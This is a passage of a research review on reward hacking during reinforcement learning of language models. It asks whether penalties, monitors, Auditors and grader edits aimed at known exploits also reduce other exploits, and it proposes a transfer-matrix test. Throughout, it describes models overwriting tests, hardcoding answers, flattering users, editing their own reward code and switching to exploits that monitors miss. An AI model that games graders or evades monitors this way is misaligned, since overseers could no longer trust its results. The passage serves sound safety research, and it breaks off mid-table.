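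### Why suppression need not spread in the same way

If learning some exploits makes a model use others, one might expect that unlearning some would make it drop the others. A small invented model shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that the probability of using exploit type $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+s_i)}}$$

where $g$ is a general willingness to cheat and $s_i$ is an inclination towards that type alone. Start with all of these at zero, so that the model uses types A and C half the time when it has the chance. A developer now penalises A until its use falls to 1.8%, which requires $g+s_A$ to fall by 4. The penalty never touches C directly.

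| What the penalty changed | Use of A | Use of C |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inclination to A | 1.8% | 50% |
| Both equally | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Only the general willingness to cheat | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The developer sees the same success on A in every row. The djinn result suggests that imitating exploits raised something like $g$ in GPT-OSS 20B, but we can't tell from it which row a penalty would produce.

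There are reasons to expect a penalty to affect $g$ less than imitation does. In the djinn experiment, every training example showed an exploit, and training made ten passes over the examples. A penalty works only while the model still produces exploits that a monitor can flag, so once A is rare, the pressure on $g$ nearly stops, even if $g$ is still high. Meanwhile, every unflagged exploit earns full reward and pushes $g$ up again. A model can also lose the inclination to cheat but keep the knowledge of how to do it. Beigi and colleagues' models did this under the correct reward, and went back to cheating when it was rewarded.

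The experiment with closed loopholes is the closest thing here to a direct test of whether suppressing some exploits also suppresses others. When some exploits stopped earning reward, the models used those that still did, so suppression did not spread. But closing a loophole only removes the reward for an exploit, while a penalty makes using the exploit worse than doing nothing, and may therefore teach a model something more general about what the developer wants.

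Vaid found a similar imbalance within a conversation. Agents who saw an accepted cheat copied it 96% of the time. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, they still copied it 68% of the time. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. These agents were not learning, so a penalty in training could work better. Still, telling a model that a cheat is unacceptable evidently does not fully undo the effect of showing it that the cheat works.

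None of this establishes that suppression stays narrow. It means that only experiments with countermeasures can settle the matter.

### Five predictions from the image record

If reward exploits behave like image attacks, such experiments should find the following.

1. Success on trained exploits will overstate protection. Image models nearly always do better under the attacks they trained on, and a developer who looks only at those can miss a loss elsewhere. After a countermeasure, then, exploit rates should fall further on the types used in training than on held-out ones. The model's search for reward makes this prediction more likely to hold than it was for images. Equal falls on both, across types that really differ in mechanism, would count against it.

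2. Protection will reach similar types more than distant ones. L2 training protects image models quite well against L-infinity attacks but poorly against warps. A model trained not to read expected answers from an exposed file should also be less likely to read them from an exposed variable, but its habit of flattering a human rater might not change. Since exploits have no agreed distance, researchers would have to fix the groups before seeing the results, or they could call any two types similar because protection had passed between them. If models do treat cheating as one concept, the difference between near and distant types should be small.

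3. Harder training on a few types can lower protection elsewhere. Beyond a certain strength, L-infinity training made image models worse against held-out attacks. For exploits, this would mean that a heavier penalty on hardcoding eventually raised the rate of some other exploit above its level under a lighter penalty. The cause would have to be different, because resisting one exploit does not logically require using another. The likely cause is displacement: the model still wants the reward and takes the easiest way left. If so, the effect should be strongest on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly, and should weaken or vanish on easy ones.

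4. Adding a few more types to training will help little against the rest, or against combinations. Training on both L-infinity and L2 attacks barely improved image models' scores on held-out types, and models trained on two attacks did worse when an attacker mixed them. The equivalent test would penalise hardcoding, then hardcoding and test overwriting, and measure a third type each time. It would also include mixed exploits, such as a replacement test function that checks only a few hardcoded answers. This prediction is weaker than it was for images, because examples of several unlike exploits might show a model what they have in common, and two pixel norms have no such lesson to teach.

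5. A broad training target will beat a list. The best union accuracy against attacks left out of training came from perceptual training, which covers a wide range of changes instead of a few named types. For exploits, a broad target might be a penalty whenever code passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, or a general instruction not to game the grader. Khursheed and colleagues' results are a warning about the instruction. They taught models a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, and then rewarded them in environments with loopholes. The models still learned to cheat on the programming tests, even when the training also rewarded them for following the rules, though they went on cheating less than the original model on School of Reward Hacks. Khursheed and colleagues did not compare the rule with penalties on a list of exploits, so the prediction remains open. It would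 fail if a list of the same cost protected equally well against types that were not on it.

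## Do countermeasures trained on known exploits reduce other exploits?

Countermeasures trained on known exploits often reduce other exploits that could not earn reward during training. When another exploit was available and the monitor missed it, models switched to it. Clean tests are still rare because most researchers test a countermeasure on new tasks that allow the same exploit.

### Penalties that also reduced a different exploit

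The most encouraging result comes from Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment in which a model can rewrite both the problem and its test. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of problems, almost always by replacing the test with a function that approves anything.

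They then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty $p$ on detected cheating. An honest solution earned 1, a failed one earned 0, and a successful cheat earned $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a successful cheat still earned 0.25, more than an honest failure. Yet cheating fell below 20%, and the share of problems the model really solved kept rising.

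To look for wider effects, Khalifa and colleagues gave the model ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCode. The model could see up to three tests per problem and could cheat by hardcoding their answers, a different mechanism from overriding a verifier. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated on HumanEval fell from 38% with no penalty to 15% with the largest penalty, and the share on LeetCode fell from 14% to 3%. A language model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

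The 38% figure is for a model that was rewarded for cheating many thousands of times during training. Before this training, the rate on HumanEval was 3%, so the penalised model still cheated there five times as often as the original. The penalty prevented about two-thirds of the spread from one exploit to another, but this doesn't show that penalising one exploit can suppress an existing habit of using another. Hardcoding also could not earn reward during training, because the arithmetic task has no list of expected outputs to copy.

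The first prediction from the image research was that success on trained exploits would overstate protection against other exploits. Cheating fell by at least four-fifths in the training environment, three-fifths on HumanEval and almost four-fifths on LeetCode. The HumanEval result gives the prediction some support, but the LeetCode result gives it very little.

Khalifa and colleagues compared three other countermeasures in the training environment:

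- Telling the model in the prompt not to tamper with the test stopped cheating faster than penalties did, but it ruined performance. The stricter of two wordings brought the true reward down to zero, and the milder one held it near 40%.
- Inoculation prompting, with a prompt that described the loophole, produced cheating on nearly every problem in training and almost none once they removed the prompt. The true reward dropped early and only partly recovered.
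- Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero throughout and gave the highest true reward, about 0.78.

Filtering worked best in the arithmetic environment, but only the penalties were tested outside it, so it is unknown whether filtering would also have worked best on HumanEval.

### When the monitor misses some exploits

Unusually, the penalty in Countdown-Code could catch every cheat through a simple comparison of files, because every cheat in that environment changes something in the files that the model should have left alone. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a more limited monitor while training Qwen3-8B in the same environment. The paper distinguishes three ways to cheat: replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each number appears only once,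 and swapping the problem for an easier one. The monitor flagged every replaced test and nothing else.

Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the test in 2.0% of attempts, removed the check in 1.6% and swapped the problem in 0.8%. Without a countermeasure, it learned to replace the test in most attempts. With a penalty, it completely stopped replacing the test and learned to remove the check in about 26% of attempts.

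This is the closest available test of whether penalising exploit types A and B also reduces type C. The monitor would have flagged no cheating, and Ward and colleagues warn that a developer could wrongly conclude that the model was honest. Overall cheating fell from most attempts to about a quarter, but the unflagged cheat became about sixteen times as common as before training. This supports the first prediction much more strongly than Khalifa and colleagues' results do.

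The result fits the other predictions less well. Protection should extend more to similar exploits than to distant ones, but here it did not extend to a similar one, since removing a check and replacing a test both mean editing the same function. The prediction about harder training was that a heavier penalty would eventually make some other exploit more common. Ward and colleagues did see displacement, but the outcome was much the same whatever the size of the penalty.

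They got a far better result by leaving the reward alone. Their method, gradient routing, adds two sets of new parameters to the model, called "retain" and "forget". It works as follows:

1. The model attempts the tasks with both sets switched on and receives the ordinary, flawed reward.
2. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the forget parameters. Otherwise it updates both sets.
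3. Alongside this, the model practises with only the retain parameters on programming problems that have no loophole.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget parameters.

With both sets switched on, the trained model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, cheating of every type fell to nearly zero, and the unflagged cheats were no more common than before training. In a version of the task where cheating is impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it did before training. When Ward and colleagues ignored the monitor and updated both sets on every attempt, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after deletion, so the routing mattered.

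The difference probably arises because the flagged cheat still earns full reward during training under gradient routing, so the model, unlike a penalised one, gains nothing by switching to another cheat. This is evidence against treating the first prediction as a general rule. How far protection spreads depends on how the countermeasure changes the model's incentives, as well as on how similar the exploits are.

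Gradient routing might do worse if the model often used an unflagged exploit from the start, because those attempts would update the retain parameters too. Results from six toy environments are somewhat reassuring. In one, a very small model earned a bonus for using any of four emphatic words, and the monitor flagged three of them. Ordinary training led the model to use both flagged and unflagged words often, and penalties led it to settle on the unflagged one. In all six, routing on the flagged forms suppressed the unflagged ones too, although in these experiments Ward and colleagues combined routing with a penalty on the version of the model they meant to keep.

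### Which exploit comes next

If a countermeasure drives a model from one exploit to another, it would help to know which one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a simple calculation usually gives the answer. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept responses with no mathematical content, and the study covered 14 patterns of this kind. For each pattern $f$, they calculated its exposure,

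$$E_f=N\,\hat p_f\,\mathrm{FPR}_f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p_f$ is the share of responses in which the untrained model produces the pattern, and $\mathrm{FPR}_f$ is the share of such responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that the pattern earns a reward at the start of training.

Suppose each step has 256 responses. A pattern that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that the model writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The calculation selects the first pattern, although the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

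In the main experiments, exploitation took hold in 12 runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a loophole. A different pattern took over in all four. Forecasts of the new pattern based on exposure before training were correct in three of the four runs, while forecasts based on acceptance rates alone were correct in none.

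All 14 patterns rely on a judge accepting an empty answer, so the new exploit differed more in form than in mechanism. Lyu and colleagues had also taught the model the patterns by fine-tuning, and without this fine-tuning no exploit emerged within 300 training steps.

Still, the calculation fits the results of Ward and colleagues' experiment. If all three cheats passed the test about equally reliably, exposure would rank them by how often the model used them before training. Replacing the test was the most common and prevailed when nothing prevented it. Removing the check was the next most common and prevailed once a penalty removed the benefit of replacing the test. Two cases checked after the fact prove little, but a developer could easily count how often a model uses each cheat before training it.

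Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation on hard problems, of which the untrained model solved about 17%, but never on easy ones, of which it solved 76%. GRPO's group scoring, described earlier, explains the difference. The finding supports one part of the third prediction, that displacement occurs mainly where honest success is rare. However, the four runs with a rejected pattern all used hard problems, so they did not test displacement on easy ones.

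Closing loopholes one at a time can also fail to stop the exploits it targets. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a simulated society that adds a rule whenever a model exploits an existing one. Over 100 rounds in five environments, the model's best scores came early, but it kept finding loopholes to the end. Many of the new rules addressed the visible terms of the reward and left the underlying mechanism intact, so later outputs often used the same exploit in a form that looked more compliant. The fourth prediction was that a slightly longer list of known exploits would help little against the rest. In this simulation, a much longer list did not reliably stop even the exploits already on it.

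### From sycophancy to code and back

Sycophancy and test tampering are much less alike than two ways of editing the same file. In their work on Adversarial Reward Auditing, Beigi and colleagues tested whether protection against one extends to the other. They studied three kinds of exploit: sycophancy, padded answers, and code gaming, which includes hardcoding outputs and manipulating tests.

In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker looks for ways to score highly with a reward model that stays fixed. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations $h$ and estimates the probability $A(h)$ that a response is genuine. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, training pushes the Hacker to maximise

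$$R(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A(h)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the reward. The second term penalizes the Hacker for being detected, and the third keeps its responses close to the original model's. The Auditor trains on Hacker responses that score higher than the answer people preferred, especially when the reasons for the higher score differ from people's usual reasons for preferring an answer. The two train in turns, and a store of past exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them.

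In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and use it to train a fresh model, whose reward is now

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R(x,y)\,A(h)^{\gamma}$$

In one test, the Auditor gave genuine responses an average score of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, a response that scores 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one that scores 0.21 keeps 4%.

The table shows what happened when an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit had to protect against all three:

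| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy, % | Response length, tokens | Code gaming, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| All three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

Among the Auditors trained on a single kind of exploit, each protected best against its own kind, which matches the first prediction. Training on either sycophancy or length also protected well against the other but poorly against code gaming, which matches the prediction about near and distant types. Before reward training, the sycophancy rate was 36.2% and the code gaming rate was 4.2%. The length Auditor prevented 84% of the rise in sycophancy from that baseline, while the sycophancy Auditor prevented only 23% of the rise in code gaming.

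Even that 23% may overstate how much the exploits share. Auditors trained on another kind of exploit and tested on code gaming, or the reverse, had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Beigi and colleagues trained Auditors on randomly chosen negative examples. These Auditors were also poor detectors, with a mean AUC of 0.58, but code gaming fell from 56.9% to 39.6%. Multiplying the reward by a noisy number below one probably weakens training in general, and weaker training produces fewer exploits of every kind. Some of the apparent transfer to code could come from this effect.

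The Auditor trained on all three kinds of exploit came within two percentage points or three tokens of the best specialist on every measure, whereas image models trained on three norms at once fell much further behind models trained on a single norm. But this Auditor was trained on every kind of exploit it was tested on, so the comparison doesn't test the fourth prediction. To do that, Beigi and colleagues would have needed to train an Auditor on two kinds of exploit and test it on the third.

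### Editing the grader

A developer can also try to make the grader less exploitable. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, did this for reward models without any further training. The models they studied turn a response into a list of internal numbers $h$ and compute its score as $w^{\top}h$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. For each known exploit pattern, Liu and colleagues collected pairs of answers in which the reward model had wrongly preferred the exploiting answer to the good one. The average difference in $h$ across those pairs gives a direction associated with the exploit. They then changed the weights to

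$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw$$

where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by these directions.

If the weights are $(3,4)$ and the first coordinate is the exploit direction, setting $\alpha=1$ changes the weights to $(0,4)$, and the exploit feature no longer affects the score. Setting $\alpha=1.25$ changes them to $(-0.75,4)$, so the feature lowers the score. Liu and colleagues chose a value of $\alpha$ above 1 for all eight reward models, so every edited model penalises the features it used to reward.

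Their benchmark has 13 exploit patterns, including fake authority, missing steps in an argument and excessive agreement with the user. They edited each reward model against the three or four patterns it handled worst among those set in law, policy and compliance, and the remaining patterns serve as a held-out test. On average over the eight models, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good answer rose from 62.3% to 86.2% on the edited patterns, but only from 79.9% to 80.9% on the others. The paper's text reports held-out gains for all eight models, but its table shows small losses for three.

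Liu and colleagues kept all the patterns from general conversation for testing. Averaged over the eight models, the score for answers that drift off topic rose from 66.8% to 72.5%, while the score for answers that put style over substance fell from 79.8% to 78.7%. So the edit was precise and gave little protection beyond its targets. Ordinary fine-tuning, with five general examples for every benchmark example, did worse on the edited patterns (69.6%) but slightly better on the others (82.1%). The comparison is not entirely fair, because the fine-tuning data may have included some patterns that the edit left out.

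These figures count the grader's mistakes on prepared pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues did not train a language model against an edited grader, so they could not see whether the model would switch to the patterns that still fooled the grader.

### From mild gaming to serious misbehaviour

In most experiments so far, the countermeasure was in place while the model was learning to exploit. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, instead tried to undo exploitation that a model had already learned. They trained a language model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They kept a final environment out of training, in which the model could edit the code that computed its own reward.

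The model trained on the earlier environments edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained the model not to game those environments, reward tampering became rarer but didn't disappear. The trained and tested exploits have very different mechanisms, so this is evidence that training against some exploits can reduce a distant type, though not eliminate it. The starting rate of about 0.14% is too low to measure precisely how much protection carried over.

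In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study of Anthropic's production training environments, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found a similar gap between settings. They first gave a model information about ways to exploit coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those exploits worked. The model learned to use the exploits and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

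The researchers then applied safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it acts through tools over many steps, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem. Safety training on a wider variety of situations, preventing the exploits, and inoculation prompting all worked much better.

The tests in this study measured general misbehaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether suppressing one exploit suppresses another. The results match the prediction that protection reaches similar cases more than distant ones. The success of more varied training also gives some support to a broad training target, and some reason to doubt the pessimistic fourth prediction, if variety in exploits helps as variety in situations does.

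### Countermeasures with a broad target

The fifth prediction was that a broad target would beat a list of known exploits. Wu and Tang built a broad target from the "shortcut" direction that they had derived from sentences about everyday life. During training on programming problems, they scored each response along that direction and reduced the reward of responses with above-average scores:

$$r'=r\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\right)\quad\text{if }z>0$$

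Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the score is above its group's average, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The penalty used no examples of coding exploits, but it still cut the rate of test rewriting from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini-instruct and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The strength $\alpha$ made a large difference, probably because it determined whether cheating was still rewarded. A successful test rewrite received a reward of 3.5 before the penalty. For a response with $z=1$, the formula reduces this to 0.9 at $\alpha=1$ and to −1.6 at $\alpha=2$. Phi-4-mini cheated 84.0% of the time with $\alpha=1$ and 24.9% with $\alpha=2$. In this case, the penalty did little to reduce cheating unless it made the exploit worse than failure.

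A second broad target did nearly as well. Wu and Tang asked a general-purpose language model whether each response seemed to exploit the evaluator, without mentioning test rewriting, and penalised the responses it flagged. The two models then cheated 31.6% and 23.6% of the time. Both methods show that a developer can reduce an exploit without naming it. But Wu and Tang tested only one exploit type and did not compare their penalties with one aimed specifically at test rewriting, so their results do not show that a broad target works better than a list of named exploits. Khursheed and colleagues tried an equally broad rule against gaming evaluations, and it failed on programming tests.

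In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor before their model had learned to cheat. They had another language model write examples of three coding exploits and trained the monitor on GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations as it processed them. When they used the monitor to adjust rewards, exploitation stayed near zero for 720 training steps with three random seeds. A simpler monitor worked just as well. Both monitors were trained on all three exploits that the environment allowed, so the test included new text and later versions of the model but no new type of exploit. This fits the results from Countdown-Code, where penalties worked well as long as the monitor covered every available exploit.

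Adding good examples can also reduce exploits more than removing bad ones. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) tested this on School of Reward Hacks, the set of tasks with openly flawed grading. A model fine-tuned on the exploits used them in 71% of responses to new tasks, compared with 12% for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the exploit examples left the rate at 71%. Replacing them with honest answers cut it to 39%, or to 36% when the honest answers were to different prompts. The new tasks came from the same 34 templates as the training tasks, so the results show transfer to new prompts, not to new exploits.

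### Making a monitor work during training

A better monitor should help with exploits that nobody has listed, since so much depends on what the monitor misses. But in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked once training began. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B in three environments with one loophole each. The model could overwrite tests in a coding task, agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis in a medical chat, or add invented facts to a biography. Penalties based on a monitor that had looked accurate beforehand often left exploits undetected, and most of the coding runs still ended in exploitation.

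Several changes helped. Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the monitor flagged more responses, which also caused more false alarms. They used a more capable language model as the judge. With monitors that read internal activations, they dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. They also replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones.

They developed these changes on the coding task and then applied them to the other two. In the medical chat, the improved monitors lowered the sycophancy rate by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge lowered the exploitation rate by 86 points, but the improved activation monitor lowered it by only 9. The design carried over fairly well to different exploits, although each environment needed its own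 monitor.

Stronger penalties suppressed exploitation better, up to a point. At the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave mostly wrong answers. The third prediction was that harder training could do damage elsewhere, and here it damaged the model's ability to do the task.

Using easier problems is the only one of these changes that doesn't rely on a monitor. Without a monitor, every run on the hard coding problems ended in exploitation, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. Doubling the length of training on the easy problems made little difference. A developer can make honest work more rewarding without knowing what an exploit looks like, so this change is more likely than most to help against held-out types. Wong and colleagues could not test that, because their coding environment had only one loophole.

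## How should protection against held-out exploits be measured?

A test of protection against held-out exploits needs an environment with several loopholes that the experimenter can open and close separately. None of the experiments described so far had every part of such a test. The test below is therefore a proposal, adapted from the way image researchers test their defences.

### A transfer matrix for exploits

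Before anyone sees a result, evaluators sort the exploit types into groups by mechanism. For each type $i$, they train a copy of the model with a countermeasure that covers only that type. They then open each loophole $j$ in turn and record $r_{ij}$, the share of tasks on which the copy uses exploit $j$. The comparison rates $r_{0j}$ come from a copy trained the same way but without a countermeasure.

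Each pair of types needs two versions of the experiment. In one, loophole $j$ stays closed during training and opens only for the test. In the other, loophole $j$ is open throughout training, but the countermeasure does not cover it. The two versions can give opposite results. Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties in their arithmetic environment also reduced hardcoding, which could not earn reward there. Ward and colleagues left a second cheat open and unmonitored, and their model switched to it.

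Every cell of the matrix also needs several runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models of two sizes 325 times on programming problems with loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole. Onset varied widely between runs with identical settings, and the medians of two sets of five such runs differed by 24% on average. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem, so the copies with and without the countermeasure have to share all of these.

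Exploits should come in several levels of difficulty, as image attacks come in several sizes. Image researchers calibrate sizes against models trained to resist the attack. Exploit researchers could calibrate difficulty against a model told to cheat. The easiest version of an exploit would be one that this model finds almost every time, and the hardest would be one it finds only occasionally. The djinn testbed, which EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes, already covers a wide range of difficulty. Its easiest exploits only require a particular string in a comment. One of the harder ones requires the submitted code to alter the test inputs before the grader uses them to compute the expected outputs.

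Protection should also be measured at several difficulty levels of the honest task. Thaman made honest work harder by adding data and decoys and tightening time limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. None of the 13 models exploited less often, and the exploit rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had never exploited the standard tasks, but did so on 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Those last two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but a countermeasure that seems to prevent all exploits on standard tasks may still fail on harder ones.

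### A score relative to direct training

Some exploits are harder to suppress than others, so a raw fall in the exploit rate is difficult to interpret. UAR solves the same problem for images by comparing a model with one trained on the tested attack. An equivalent for exploits would be

$$T_{ij}=\frac{r_{0j}-r_{ij}}{r_{0j}-r_{jj}}$$

The score is the reduction in exploit $j$ from a countermeasure trained on exploit $i$, divided by the reduction from one trained on $j$ itself. A score of 100% means the developer would have gained nothing by knowing about exploit $j$ in advance.

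Beigi and colleagues published enough figures on their Auditors, the networks that reduce the reward of suspicious responses, for a worked example. Without an Auditor, their model gamed 61.3% of programming tasks. An Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered this to 48.2%, and one trained on all three kinds of exploit lowered it to 21.4%. With the all-exploit Auditor as the reference, the sycophancy Auditor scores

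$$\frac{61.3-48.2}{61.3-21.4}=\frac{13.1}{39.9}\approx 33\%$$

on code gaming. On response length, the same Auditor scores

$$\frac{347-178}{347-165}=\frac{169}{182}\approx 93\%$$

Using the Auditor trained on the tested exploit alone as the reference, as the definition of $T_{ij}$ requires, changes these scores by only a point or two. The full matrix, in percent, is then:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
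|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 100 | 91 | 31 |
| Length | 89 | 100 | 23 |
| Code gaming | 52 | 55 | 100 |

By this calculation, an Auditor trained on code gaming gives half the possible protection against sycophancy and length, but poor detectors score about as well. The ones that Beigi and colleagues trained on randomly chosen negative examples score 59% on sycophancy, 56% on length and 45% on code gaming. The comparison is rough because those detectors come from an experiment on a different model, but only the transfer between sycophancy and length clearly beats them. The proposed test should therefore include a placebo, such as a monitor that flags responses at random as often as the real one does.

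A relative score also doesn't show how much exploitation remains. A model that scored 100% on code gaming would still game 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 4.2% before reward training. And if direct training barely reduces an exploit, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take almost any value. The same happens when several loopholes are open at once and the model without a countermeasure settles on one exploit, leaving $r_{0j}$ near zero for the others. Evaluations therefore have to report the raw rates alongside the score.

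The formula also works for prompts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted a folder containing the solution and the tests in each of 89 command-line tasks. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on reading the folder reduced it to zero, so the warning scores 54% relative to the ban. Google's gemini-3.1-pro opened the files in 47.7% of tasks with neither instruction, 59.8% with the warning and 16.3% with the ban, so the warning scores −39%.

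### When a low rate means that the model found nothing

A low rate of cheating on a held-out exploit can mean either that the countermeasure made the model less inclined to cheat or that the model never found the exploit. For example, Khalifa and colleagues observed less cheating on LeetCode than on HumanEval for every model, and suggest that cheating is harder on LeetCode's more difficult problems.

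The experiments of Lyu and colleagues show that finding no exploitation can be misleading. Their untrained model produced one of the 14 exploit patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per training step, or about nine in a run of 300 steps. In the runs where exploitation took hold, the judge had first rewarded between 234 and 804 responses containing the pattern. A 300-step run from the untrained model was therefore almost certain to end without exploitation taking hold. When Lyu and colleagues added the patterns to the fine-tuning data and repeated the three runs, exploitation took hold in all three.

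One check is to ask the model to look for the exploit. If it succeeds when asked and abstains otherwise, it has the ability to exploit but not the tendency. Qwen 3 32B showed this pattern in the djinn fine-tuning experiment. The check can give a false negative, since a model that finds nothing on request may still find the exploit over thousands of training steps. Deng and colleagues found that a model that rarely hacks at first can discover an exploit during reinforcement learning and quickly begin using it much more often.

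The stronger check is more reinforcement learning with the held-out loophole open. Suppose a countermeasure covered exploits A and B, and the model then showed a low rate of C. The experiment would run as follows:

1. Take the protected model and a control copy that had the same amount of training with every loophole closed.
2. Train both in an environment where only loophole C is open, with no countermeasure.
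3. Repeat with several random seeds, and record the onset of hacking and the share of tasks that each copy solves honestly.
4. Run the experiment again after adding the same few examples of C to both copies' fine-tuning data, so that both certainly encounter the exploit.

If both copies adopt C at about the same step, the earlier low rate was not a sign of lasting protection. If the protected copy adopts C much later or never, the countermeasure changed something that carries over to C. Alternatively, the delay may occur because heavy penalties make a model slower to pick up any new behaviour, honest or not. Rewarding both copies for a harmless habit, such as a particular comment style, would show whether the protected copy is just a slower learner.

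Training also has to continue past the first exploit. In four experiments, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns, and the judge accepted the less common one more often. The more common pattern took hold first in all four, but by step 300 the other had replaced it in three.

Estimating how likely an exploit is while it is still too rare to observe would take less compute than a training run. EleutherAI tried this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on exploits, letting the copy write the opening reasoning, and having the original model continue from there. Early in training, the estimated exploit rates were too low by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate cannot yet replace the training run.

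### Union scores, combinations and honest work

The union score would be the share of tasks on which the model uses no exploit, whichever loophole is open. If a model uses each of three exploits on 10 of 100 tasks, its union score is 70% if the tasks are all different and 90% if they are the same ten, with partial overlap falling in between. The average exploit rate is 10% in every case. The union score matters most for a model that will go through more reinforcement learning, because training can reinforce a single remaining exploit. Reports should also give the number of attempts per task, because an exploit that appears in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

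The test should also leave several loopholes open at once, since agents combine exploits. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 records of agents at work and found reward hacking in 314, of which 80 contained more than one independent episode. (Some of these may have repeated the same type of exploit.) Agents can also mix cheating with honest work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that agents often hardcode some cases and write a general solution for the rest, which can pass many of the hidden tests. The closest equivalent of the mixed image attacks would be two loopholes that each earn half the reward, so that only a model using both earns all of it. A countermeasure trained on each exploit separately might miss the pair if its monitor looks for one complete exploit at a time.

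Finally, the test has to measure honest performance, because a countermeasure can reduce exploitation by weakening training. When Beigi and colleagues used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.6% to 53.8%, but the model lost 9.1 points on a measure of helpfulness. The most informative report would divide all attempts into four groups: honest successes, exploits, honest failures, and attempts where the model said it could not do the task.

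Counting cheating only among successful attempts can distort comparisons between models, because a model that stops cheating often fails the task instead, which removes that task from the count. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) checked how Anthropic's models had passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair problems. Of the tasks in the comparison, Claude Fable 5 passed 49 and cheated on 73% of them, while its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 36 and cheated on 11%. Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 tasks that only it passed. The improvement was still real, since on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%.

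### Which existing suites could serve?

Published suites of exploits test three different things. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, which tests whether a language model can detect exploits in recorded coding sessions. RewardHackBench, which Liu and colleagues used to test their edits, checks whether a reward model prefers a good answer to one that uses an exploit. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, EvilGenie and djinn give a model a task with a loophole and record what it does.

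| Suite | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 517 sessions, 249 of them without exploits; 54 exploit categories | Detection |
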